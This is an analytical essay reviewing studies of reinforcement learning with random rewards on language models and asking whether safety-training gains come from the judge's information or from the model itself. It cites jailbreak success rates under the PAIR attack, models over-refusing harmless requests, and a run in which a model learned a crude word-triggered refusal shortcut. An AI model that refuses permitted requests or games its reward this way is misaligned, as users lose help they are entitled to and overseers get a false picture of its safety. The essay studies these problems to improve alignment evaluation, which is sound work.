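Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two algorithms that use clipping, PPO and GRPO, and two that don't, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO compares each answer's score with the mean of the other answers' scores, which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor. REBEL adjusts the relative probability of two answers to fit the difference in their rewards. Both RLOO and REBEL improved performance with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. Performance did change under PPO and GRPO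 with random rewards, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

They also tried a problem with no language model, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of two options with the same average payoff. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the textbook policy-gradient method, did not. When the scores are random, dividing by the standard deviation can't push the policy in either direction on average, so clipping is the most likely cause of this drift.

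The two-option result fits the clipping account better than the language-model result does. If GRPO steadily strengthened existing habits, two runs from the same model should move in the same direction. In the language-model result, one run rose and the other fell, which looks more like chance.

### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping affects the policy but deny that it explains the gains. They calculate how much the upper limit changes the training objective for one answer. If $K$ is the total change over the answer's $L$ tokens, $\eta$ is the size of the update and $u$ is the chance that a token passes the upper limit, then for a small enough $\eta$

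$$\mathbb{E}|K|\le c_1\eta\sqrt{L}+\min\!\left(c_2\,\eta\sqrt{u}\,L,\ c_3\,\eta^3L\right)$$

The bound shrinks with the size of the update, and its second term also shrinks if few tokens reach the limit. The paper concludes that clipping by itself provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards.

The bound is too weak to support that conclusion. The constant $c_1$ equals $\sqrt{2e(G-1)}$ divided by the smallest probability the policy gives any token. With 16 answers per group and a smallest probability of one in a million, $c_1$ is about nine million, so the bound guarantees little unless the updates are extremely small. It also limits only the effect of a single update. Because the rest of the update averages zero, even a small push in a consistent direction could add up over hundreds of steps. The gains without clipping are better evidence that something else is involved.

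Chen and colleagues do attribute one effect to clipping, a fall in entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible answers, so a policy that nearly always gives the same answer has low entropy. A standard approximation for the change in entropy after one update is

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{new}}-\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}}\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(o\mid q),\,A\big)$$

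With random rewards, the advantage $A$ is independent of the answer, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant under the approximation. In practice, entropy changed. The approximation leaves out clipping and higher-order terms. When Chen and colleagues include them, they find that clipping lowers entropy and makes the policy more confident.

Both groups find that clipping narrows the policy, but they disagree about whether narrowing raises accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that narrowing alone isn't enough to raise it. In their experiments, according to Mao and colleagues, performance could improve whether entropy rose or fell.

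Clay and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The policy became slightly narrower, as measured by entropy, but its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects instead, entropy rose and all three scores collapsed around step 400. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with 100 mathematics prompts, as in the original experiments. But with 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, its entropy jumped at the first step, its MATH score barely improved and its AMC score fell.

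Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training reinforces what the model already tends to do, which helps if that behavior is correct and hurts if it isn't. This fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not OLMo 3, whose usual answers to GSM8K questions were right 86% of the time before training. The narrow sets also had a hundredth as many prompts as the broad ones, so training repeated each prompt far more often. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of subject and repetition.

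### Do strong models lose less?

Chen and colleagues base their own explanation on the model's accuracy. They compare random rewards with those an error-free checker would give the same answers, and treat the mismatch as damage. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. If 12 of 16 answers are right, rewarding each answer by a fair coin flip rewards two wrong ones on average. If only four are right, it rewards six. A strong model should therefore suffer less damage and be more likely to improve.

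This may explain why random rewards harm some models less than others. It doesn't explain why they would help, since a coin-flip reward is as likely to penalise a right answer as to reward it. On average, it pushes the model neither toward nor away from right answers, however accurate the model is. Accuracy also didn't prevent OLMo 3 from losing more than half its GSM8K score.

Mao and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of training depends only on the answers and rewards. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to a smaller, more task-focused dataset. Each version generated a set of answers to synthetic word problems, and coin flips determined the rewards. The researchers then trained each version on each set, keeping the answers and their rewards the same for both versions. The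 table summarises 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of version and answer set, with accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Version in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
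| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from both sets, so the mix of right and wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. The answers still seem to matter, because both versions had larger mean gains with the later version's answers.

The mean gain of 4.5 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best of the 16 runs in that row gained 66.5 points and contributes almost 4.2 points to the mean. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than you might expect from the earlier version. The comparison in the last two rows is stronger evidence, because even without its best run, the later version would have gained nearly 12 points on average from its own answers, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version.

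### Training on meaningless questions

Mao and colleagues also trained an even later version of OLMo-2-7B on prompts with no problem to solve. In one condition, the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but random tokens replaced the question. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. They ran each condition with 32 seeds and tested the trained models on real word problems, on which the model scored 20.5% before this training.

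The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every measurement in every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training still changed the model without the instruction, because the added parameters grew slightly larger than they did with it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with eight seeds per condition.

In the runs that improved, the model can't have learned from the content of the training questions, because they had none. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model produce something like mathematical working, and some sequences of random rewards strengthened a useful way of producing it. The result also makes it hard to argue that random rewards help only by bringing back memorised answers to the training problems. But the 68.5% came from one run out of 32 and is not typical.

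The useful change may have been shallow. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model might just learn to produce answers more reliably. Their tests cut every answer off at 96 tokens, so a model that learned to reach the result sooner could score higher without getting better at arithmetic. Learning to write the required marker before the final number is a less likely explanation, because the main scoring method also accepted answers without the marker.

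### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its current state under stated limits on training. Formally, if $J$ measures performance on a task and $B$ is the training budget, the reachability of a starting model $\theta_0$ is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

This is the highest expected performance that any permitted training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ can achieve within the budget. If no permitted procedure uses information about correctness, the mean gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how much the model can improve without that information.

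A model's current accuracy doesn't predict this potential well. Two versions of OLMo-2-7B both scored 3.5% on the word problems, but after training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. The effect of random rewards also depended on how far the model's original training had gone. A very early version gained less than a point with either correct or random rewards. By the end of main training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. Random rewards produced large mean gains only after the switch to task-focused data, which included problems in the style of GSM8K.

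Reachability describes this pattern but can't explain it if the only evidence that a model can reach a higher score is that random rewards raised it. Mao and colleagues have some independent evidence from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Versions that responded well to random rewards also tended to learn more from solutions with the numbers hidden. This suggests that the later versions had become easier to improve on such problems, whatever the training method.

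The random-reward runs also had a possible source of bias. Mao and colleagues included a drift penalty, but as implemented, its gradient did not depend on the reference model and made whatever the policy had written slightly less likely. Under ideal sampling this effect would average to zero, but the runs excluded the least likely tokens and averaged over answers of different lengths, so the full update may not have averaged to zero. The penalty had the same weight for every version of the model, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. The runs with correct rewards did not include it, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the two kinds of run to the rewards alone.

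### A steady push or a lucky run?

A simple calculation shows how chance alone could change a model. Suppose a model has one adjustable habit, such as writing code, which appears in 65% of its answers. If coin tosses move the log-odds of that habit up or down in small, equal steps, the habit will reach 95% before it falls to 5% in about 60% of runs. If the habit improves accuracy, most runs will get better and a large minority will get worse, even though the average step is zero.

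The same explanation suggests why a gain can last. GRPO can strengthen or weaken a habit only when some answers in a group have it and others don't. For a single habit that appears in a share $p$ of answers, the covariance formula of Mao and colleagues implies that the typical random push on its log-odds is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the push is less than half as large at 95% as at 65%. A run that has settled into a habit, good or bad, will therefore tend to keep it. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high once it was high, and OLMo 3 may have settled into a habit that harmed its arithmetic.

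Chance alone does not easily explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so regularly in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. It improved with all four coins that ever gave a reward, and across seeds when clipping was on. If each coin had a 60% chance of improving the model, all four would do so only about 13% of the time. Clipping could push the model further towards its common habit. But Oertell and colleagues saw the same model improve in one GRPO run and get worse in another, so either the push is weak or it depends on details of the set-up.

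The most plausible explanation is that random rewards change the policy, the model's earlier training determines whether a small change can lead to a better way of answering, and clipping can bias these changes towards what the model already does. This doesn't explain why random rewards helped some versions of OLMo-2-7B and harmed others from the same stage of training.

It also means that the best run and the average run measure different things. The best of 16 runs shows that a score is attainable, but picking it out requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of $N$ runs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about correctness, which is four bits for 16 runs. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

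They selected their settings in a similar way, choosing the learning rate and the weight of the faulty drift penalty after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, of which only about 11% counted as gains. When gains are that rare, a handful of seeds can easily produce none. Even if eight runs all fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 37%.

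## Whether safety gains could come from the model and not the judge

Random rewards have raised mathematics scores, so they might also raise safety scores. This argument rests on analogy, because no known published safety-training study includes a run with random rewards. People often summarize the argument by saying that safety training only elicits what the model could already do, but that can mean three different things.

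### Three meanings of "only elicitation"

| Claim about the gain | Could the untrained model already behave this way? | Would random scores have produced the same gain? |
|---|---|---|
| It needed no information from the judge | Yes | Yes |
| Training used the judge's scores to select among existing behaviours | Yes | No |
| The model gained a new ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones | No | No |

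Calling a gain "elicitation" answers only the question in the middle column. A developer deciding whether to pay for a better judge needs the answer in the right-hand column, because selection is a form of elicitation that still requires a signal from the judge.

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon, derive a formula that shows how selection works. Let $g(r)$ be the average reward for a kind of answer $r$ to a prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the drift penalty. The policy that best trades reward against drift gives that kind of answer the probability

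$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{e^{g(r)/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, so the reward can only change how common the existing answers are.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, the judge passes refusals 70 percentage points more often than harmful answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^7$, or about 1,100, so the model ends up refusing 98% of the time. If a coin toss replaces the judge, every kind of answer has the same average reward, so the refusal rate stays at 5%. The whole increase therefore came from the judge's information, even though the model could already write refusals.

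### The argument against crediting the judge

The argument has three premises:

1. GRPO can raise a score without an informative reward.
2. Models entering safety training already refuse most harmful requests.
3. Safety judges often make mistakes.

These points supposedly imply that a higher safety score is weak evidence that the judge helped. Even if that is right, the judge may still have contributed to the gain, since a result can be weak evidence for the cause that produced it.

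### Can a safety score rise without an informative reward?

In mathematics, gains can come from the model and not the reward, but Oertell and colleagues stress that this happens only with certain models and settings. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues averaged six runs per model and found that stronger models were more likely to improve with random rewards. If the same held for safety, a model that already refused most harmful requests would be a good candidate for such a gain.

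One proposed mechanism is that clipping makes a model settle on its most common behaviour. Whether that would make the model safer depends on how consistently it responds to the same request. Two models could both give harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests, but one has a 30% chance of complying with any request, while the other always complies with the same 30% and refuses the rest. If each settles on its most common response to each request, the first stops giving harmful answers and the second doesn't change.

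Real models seem closer to the consistent one. If each answer had an independent 30% chance of being harmful, only about 6% of groups of eight answers would have identical scores and so give no training signal. In Lee and colleagues' runs with 0/1 scores, 92% of Llama's groups had identical scores, although this is partly because the model got safer during training.

Cho and colleagues come closest to direct evidence, because they measured safety after training with rewards unrelated to it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). Supervised training on worked solutions raised it by about 25 points. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leaves safety essentially unchanged.

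However, the results behind the average differ widely. The table gives the percentage of answers that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful on the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1 | 28.2 |
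| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9 | 15.7 |

Harmful answers became less common only in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained most from random rewards in mathematics. Their rate fell by 10 points with GRPO and by almost 25 with REINFORCE++, a related algorithm. So a safety score can improve a lot without a safety judge supplying the rewards. But the improvement may be shallow, because the average score from a second evaluator, which rates harm from 0 to 4, barely changed (from 2.90 to 2.86 with GRPO and 2.76 with REINFORCE++). HarmBench's classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become worse at giving harmful help without refusing more often.

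Cho and colleagues also prove that safety can't change if it is statistically independent of the reward. Write $s$ for the chance that a kind of answer is safe and $w$ for the factor $e^{g/\beta}$ by which training reweights it. At the optimum, the change in the safety rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance is zero under independence, and also under a random reward, because a random reward gives every kind of answer the same $w$. This seems to prove that any safety gain must come from information in the reward.

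But if $s$ stood for correctness instead of safety, the same formula would rule out the 21-point gain that Shao and colleagues measured with random rewards. The formula describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum, whereas a real run makes a limited number of noisy, clipped updates. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit for rewards that are not independent of safety, but it is very loose. If a model solves a problem half the time and training removes every failure, the safety rate on that problem could change by 100 percentage points and still be within the limit.

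A defender of the elicitation argument can also reply that these runs didn't train on harmful prompts. A model practising algebra rarely writes a refusal, so training has few refusals to strengthen or weaken. In safety training, the policy writes both refusals and harmful answers, and even random scores would directly strengthen or weaken them. The formula doesn't cover the Amazon experiment either, because it applies to prompts in the training set and the safety tests used other prompts. The study gives some reason to doubt that GRPO makes models safer whatever the reward, but it can't show what random scores would do in training on harmful prompts.

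### Do models already refuse most harmful requests?

Ordinary chat models already refuse most harmful requests that are made directly. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from three such models, which had attack success rates between 1.9% and 6.1% on StrongREJECT. The models were less safe under PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR succeeded 10.8% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 44.4% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67.7% against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

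Many reasoning models don't refuse most direct harmful requests either. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Their average rates of safe answers across four safety benchmarks ranged from 35.8% to 68.4%. The smallest model answered 18.2% of StrongREJECT's prompts safely, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary chat model of the same size and family.

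So the premise tends to hold where there is little room for improvement. An attack success rate of 3.5% on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts is 11 harmful answers, so training can remove at most 11. The large gains come from disguised requests and from models that don't refuse reliably.

But the elicitation argument requires only that the model sometimes refuse the prompts where it usually fails, so it doesn't really depend on the premise in this form. A model that refuses 5% of the time has enough refusals for training to select, as in the example above.

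### A refusal check in place of a judge

*AlphaAlign* is probably the best evidence that safety training can work without a judge of harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge with a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Each training prompt had a label saying whether it was harmful, and the safety reward was

$$R=\begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

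$V_f$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format, $V_r$ is 1 if it is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. On harmless prompts, a separate model added a bonus for above-average helpfulness. Training used PPO and took fewer than 200 steps.

The attack success rate under PAIR fell from 67.7% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 44.4% to 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 10.8% to 0.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On CoCoNot, a test of over-refusal, the two smaller models handled slightly more harmless questions correctly (about 91%, up from 89%), while the larger model's score dropped from 96.3% to 93.1%.

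Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety gains to the models' "safety self-awareness", which they think models pick up from their original training data. They point to earlier findings that a model's internal activations differ between harmful and harmless inputs. They also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the safety reward alone. The model learned to recognise harmful requests early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling.

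The reward here was still informative. The refusal check did not assess harm, but the labels specified which prompts the model should refuse, and for most harmful requests a judge could add little more information. The result therefore supports selection. It also suggests that when training with a judge improves safety, much of the gain may come from the prompt labels.

The prompt may have helped too. Its template told the model to assess the safety of each question before answering and gave it a sentence to use for refusals. Zhang and colleagues say this made correct responses more likely from the start. Task cues also mattered in the random-reward experiments on OLMo. Reasoning about safety was not always necessary. A simpler baseline that gave generic refusals reached the same 0.2% under PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although it handled fewer harmless questions correctly (87.3%).

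### How much information is in a thousand examples?

*STAR-1* used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each, guided by a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria, and only 2,368 got full marks on all of them. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of these, balanced across topics and sources.

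Training on those examples raised the average safety rate of the five reasoning models from 54% to 94%, a gain of 40 percentage points that is described in the paper as a "40% improvement". The smallest model gained 54.5 points and the largest 27.7. Training took about 40 updates, with 128 examples per update and five passes through the data.

Such a large change from so little data suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to answer safely. Sun and colleagues used even less data, training their models on answers to 100 of the *STAR-1* prompts before reinforcement learning. The safety rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT rose from 32.9% to 89.5%, while that of a 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 52.1% to 56.9%. The larger jump is puzzling, because the settings they report (one pass, with a batch size of 128) allow only one update.

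But a small dataset can still be informative. Each example shows the model exactly what to write, whereas a 0/1 score gives at most one bit of information about an answer. Suppose a demonstration is 500 tokens long and each token gives the model one bit of new information. A thousand demonstrations would then contain 500,000 bits. A GRPO run of the size used by Lee and colleagues produces 76,800 scores. If those were 0/1 scores, they would provide at most 76,800 bits, less than a sixth as much.

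The content of the examples also makes a big difference. SafeChain is a safety dataset with 40,000 examples, 40 times as many as *STAR-1*. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, SafeChain raised the safety rate on StrongREJECT from about 50% to 60%, while *STAR-1* raised it to 99%. If almost any training were enough to bring out refusals, the two results should have been much closer.

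The gain also depends on how the model is trained. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen and colleagues ran *STAR-1* on the same kind of model, and its safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36% to only 52%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported a rise from 36% to 99%. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

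### Prompts on which the model never refuses

GRPO can select refusals only if the policy writes some. In the harmful-prompt experiment by Chen and colleagues, all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups, a failure they call advantage collapse. If every prompt had the same chance of an unsafe answer, that chance would have to be about 92%. More likely, the model complied almost every time with some prompts and much less often with others.

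They call the other failure unsafe diversification. In a silent group, only the drift penalty and the bonus for varied output act on the policy. If all the answers within reach are unsafe, Chen and colleagues show that the best policy for those two terms is

$$\pi^*(y\mid q)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H}$$

where $\lambda_{KL}$ is the weight of the drift penalty and $\lambda_H$ the weight of the bonus. They set both to 1, so $\alpha$ is a half. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would then move to 67% and 33%. The model varies how it complies but gets no closer to refusing.

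On these prompts the scores contained no information, and the model kept giving unsafe answers. This counts against the idea that training draws out safe behaviour by itself, but it isn't a test of random rewards, because random scores would still change the policy.

To fix the problem, Chen and colleagues gave the policy a safe answer to imitate for every harmful prompt. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe answers during training from 24% to 50%. For prompts that the policy never refused, it needed an example of a refusal, because even a better judge would have had no refusals to reward.

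Their results for ordinary GRPO also show that a safety reward doesn't guarantee a safer model. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three tests and the percentage of safe prompts refused on XSTest, before and after training.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 to 32.6 | 8.3 to 32.0 | 43.0 to 34.5 | 0.8 to 0.8 |
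| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 to 27.7 | 4.5 to 2.2 | 38.4 to 30.1 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 to 31.9 | 63.6 to 24.0 | 53.2 to 36.5 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 to 18.8 | 54.0 to 7.7 | 49.7 to 12.4 | 0.4 to 25.6 |

Qwen3-4B gave almost four times as many harmful answers on StrongREJECT after training, even though it improved on the other two tests. The models that started least safe gained the most, which is consistent with large gains needing room for improvement. The drift penalty had a weight of 1, a thousand times the weight in Lee and colleagues' runs, so it may have limited the Qwen3 models' gains.

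### Stricter, or better at telling requests apart?

A model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates this kind of strictness from a real ability to discriminate. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model handles safely and $F$ is the share of harmless requests it refuses, the sensitivity index is

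$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that only becomes stricter keeps about the same $d'$.

For the HarmBench and XSTest results in the table above, the index falls from 2.1 to 2.0 for R1-Distill-7B and from 2.6 to 1.5 for R1-Distill-8B. These numbers are rough, because the two tests cover different topics and the untrained 8B model refused only one of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. But they provide no evidence that GRPO made either model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

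*AlphaAlign* did better on this measure. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the index based on PAIR and CoCoNot rose from 0.8 to 3.0. The untrained model already scored 3.0 when the harmful requests were direct, so training may have extended a distinction the model already made to cover disguised requests, rather than adding a new ability.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) describes how a safety score can rise without the model understanding much about safety. In one reinforcement learning run, the reward climbed quickly over the first 40 steps. Over-refusal rose too, and the model's safety depended more and more on the standard chat formatting around each request. From step 40 to step 100, the formatting mattered less, but over-refusal kept rising. Liu and colleagues think the model had started to react to sensitive words such as "exploit". After that, the reward was close to its maximum,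 and little signal remained to correct the habit.

If they are right, the policy did use the reward's information, since refusing earned points, but it learned a crude rule. Such a run would pass a test of whether the scores mattered but fail a test of whether the model had become better at recognising harm.

### How much do the judge's mistakes matter?

Safety judges make mistakes, including some that favour refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a harmless request to which the policy gave four answers. The judge was instructed to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases, but in its pairwise comparisons a refusal came second with 2 points out of 3, ahead of two answers that tried to help. GRPO would give that refusal an advantage of +0.63 on these scores.

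Judges can also be quite accurate when the criteria are specific. In Sun and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's grades on 90% to 94% of the answers they checked, depending on the criterion. The two annotators in the Jev study agreed with each other far less. How often judges err depends heavily on the answers and the standard.

Sun and colleagues also compared two graders, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by 0.10 on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.20. Yet the same reasoning model's average safety rate rose from 52.6% to 98.7% with GPT-4o as its grader and to 97.5% with Qwen2.5-7B.

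Doubling the grader's error made almost no difference. The theory of random errors predicts this if both graders were right more often than not and training ran long enough, so the result alone doesn't show that the grades hardly mattered. Both graders also worked from prompt-specific guidelines, so they shared a good deal of information.

Sun and colleagues note that the trained model ended up safer than its graders, since the grader Qwen2.5-7B answered safely only 72.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that training drew out the model's own ability to reason about safety. They may be right, but how safely a model answers is a poor measure of how well it grades, because recognising a harmful answer with a list of risks to hand is easier than resisting a disguised request.

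A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the reward's content mattered. Sun and colleagues removed the score for avoiding malicious content and kept the scores for reasoning about safety, consistency and usefulness. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety rate on WildJailbreak was then 66.4%, compared with 98.4% under the full reward and 64.0% before reinforcement learning. On StrongREJECT it was 78.2% instead of 99.6%. With only the three remaining scores, GRPO produced almost none of the usual gain on WildJailbreak and about half of it on StrongREJECT. If any reward could have brought out the safe behaviour, removing one of four scores should have lowered the safety rates much less.

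### Why agreement between judges doesn't settle it

The attack success rate fell with several different judges in the Jev study, but their verdicts may not be the cause. The runs shared a starting model, prompts, an algorithm and a division of requests into harmful and harmless. If one of those caused the improvement, it would appear with every judge.

The judges' scores also share information, because any reasonable judge scores a plain refusal above dangerous instructions. *AlphaAlign* got large gains from a phrase search that could do little more than tell the two apart. If training with several judges gives the same result, that may show only that this simple distinction is enough. It can't show that the judges were right on harder cases, especially since Lee and colleagues found that a second judge missed the same harmful answers as the first.

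All 12 Llama runs in that study ended with a lower attack success rate on HarmBench than the untrained model. If each run had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all 12 getting better would be 1 in 4,096, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Clipping can't explain the improvement either, because clipping has no effect with one update per batch. The scores therefore probably supplied useful information. It is unknown how much of that information came from the judges' verdicts on individual answers and how much came from the sorting of the prompts.

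### What a higher score is worth as evidence

A gain counts in favour of the judge only to the extent that it would have been less likely without the judge's information. Bayes' rule expresses this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{informative scores})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{random scores})}$$

Suppose 95% of runs with a working judge improve. If 10% of runs with random scores also improved, improvement would be 9.5 times as likely with a working judge, and a single successful run would be fairly strong evidence that the judge works. If 60% did, improvement would be only about 1.6 times as likely, and the same run would be very weak evidence. No one has measured how often random scores lead to improvement in safety training. Experiments in mathematics can't be used to estimate it, because their results varied so much between models.

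The ratio would be higher for some results than for others. Random drift could plausibly produce a small drop in attack success on one benchmark in a single run. A large drop in every run, with no rise in over-refusal, would be much harder to get from random scores. As long as informative scores make a gain at least as likely as random ones do, the ratio can't fall below 1, so a gain can't count against the judge, though it may add almost nothing to the case for it.

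## Training runs that isolate the judge's contribution

A developer can measure a safety judge's contribution most directly by repeating the training without the judge's information. This control run changes only the rule that assigns the scores. The starting model, prompts, group size, learning rate, drift penalty, number of steps and method of choosing the final checkpoint stay the same. If the results differ consistently over several repeats, the change in scoring caused the difference.

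What the difference measures depends on the replacement scores.

| Run | How an answer gets its score | What a comparison with the real judge measures |
|---|---|---|
| No training | It gets none | Everything that training changed |
| Coin flips | A coin toss decides | The judge's information, mixed with a change in the number of updates |
| Shuffled scores | The judge scores the group, and a random draw deals those scores out again | The link between verdicts and answers |
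| Format only | 1 if it follows the required layout | What the verdicts add to tidier output |
| Majority behaviour | 1 if it does what most of the group did | What the verdicts add to the model's own tendencies |
| Inverted judge | The judge's score, reversed | Whether the direction of the verdicts matters |
| Better judge or human labels | A more accurate verdict | What the judge's errors cost |

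### What each run can show

The untrained model needs the same prompt template, sampling settings and evaluator as the trained ones. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain may come from the test set-up, as it did in several mathematics studies. If training includes a drift penalty, a run in which every answer scores 0 shows what the penalty does on its own.

A format-only reward matters most for reasoning models, which may fail to finish their reasoning or give a final answer. Learning the format can raise or lower a safety score. For example, an answer that is cut off may be too short to be harmful, so a model that learns to finish its answers can look less safe. If a chat model already follows the format, the answers in nearly every group get the same reward, which provides no training signal, so this run hardly differs from no training.

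The majority-behaviour reward needs a classifier that separates refusals from other answers, but it doesn't require judging which is right. If a model refuses a harmful request 75% of the time, refusals are the majority in 89% of groups of eight and harmful answers in 3% (the rest are ties), so training pushes the model towards refusing. If it refuses a request only 25% of the time, training pushes it towards giving the harmful answer.

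This reward can also reduce over-refusal, because a model that answers most harmless requests learns to answer nearly all of them. A model could therefore improve on both harmful and harmless requests, and look better at telling them apart, even though the reward contains no verdict about harm. Its sensitivity index from signal detection theory would also rise, so a higher index doesn't show that the judge was needed.

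Inverting a judge's 0/1 scores reverses the sign of every advantage, and the same groups still have zero advantages, at least until the two policies diverge. If harm decreases with both the real judge and the inverted one, the verdicts can't be the main cause. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because a model that answers 10% of harmful requests can improve by at most 10 percentage points but worsen by up to 90. The inverted run may therefore change it far more than the real judge does. The inverted run also deliberately trains a model to be harmful, which is a reason to keep it short and contained.

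A run with human labels would show how much the judge's errors affect training, but few developers could afford one. A run the size of Lee and colleagues' produces 76,800 answers, about 30,700 of them to harmful prompts. Labelling those at a minute each would take 512 hours. A stronger model is the practical substitute for human labellers, though higher accuracy on a fixed test may not lead to better training. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than the usual one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also describe a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

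### Why coin flips are a poor match

A clear advantage of coin flips as a control is that independent tosses carry no information about which answers are correct, as Mao and colleagues prove. If the developer also makes every other training decision without using the checker, including when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, then replacing the checker with any other one leaves the probabilities of all possible training runs unchanged. A developer who stops the coin-flip run when its safety score looks best reintroduces information.

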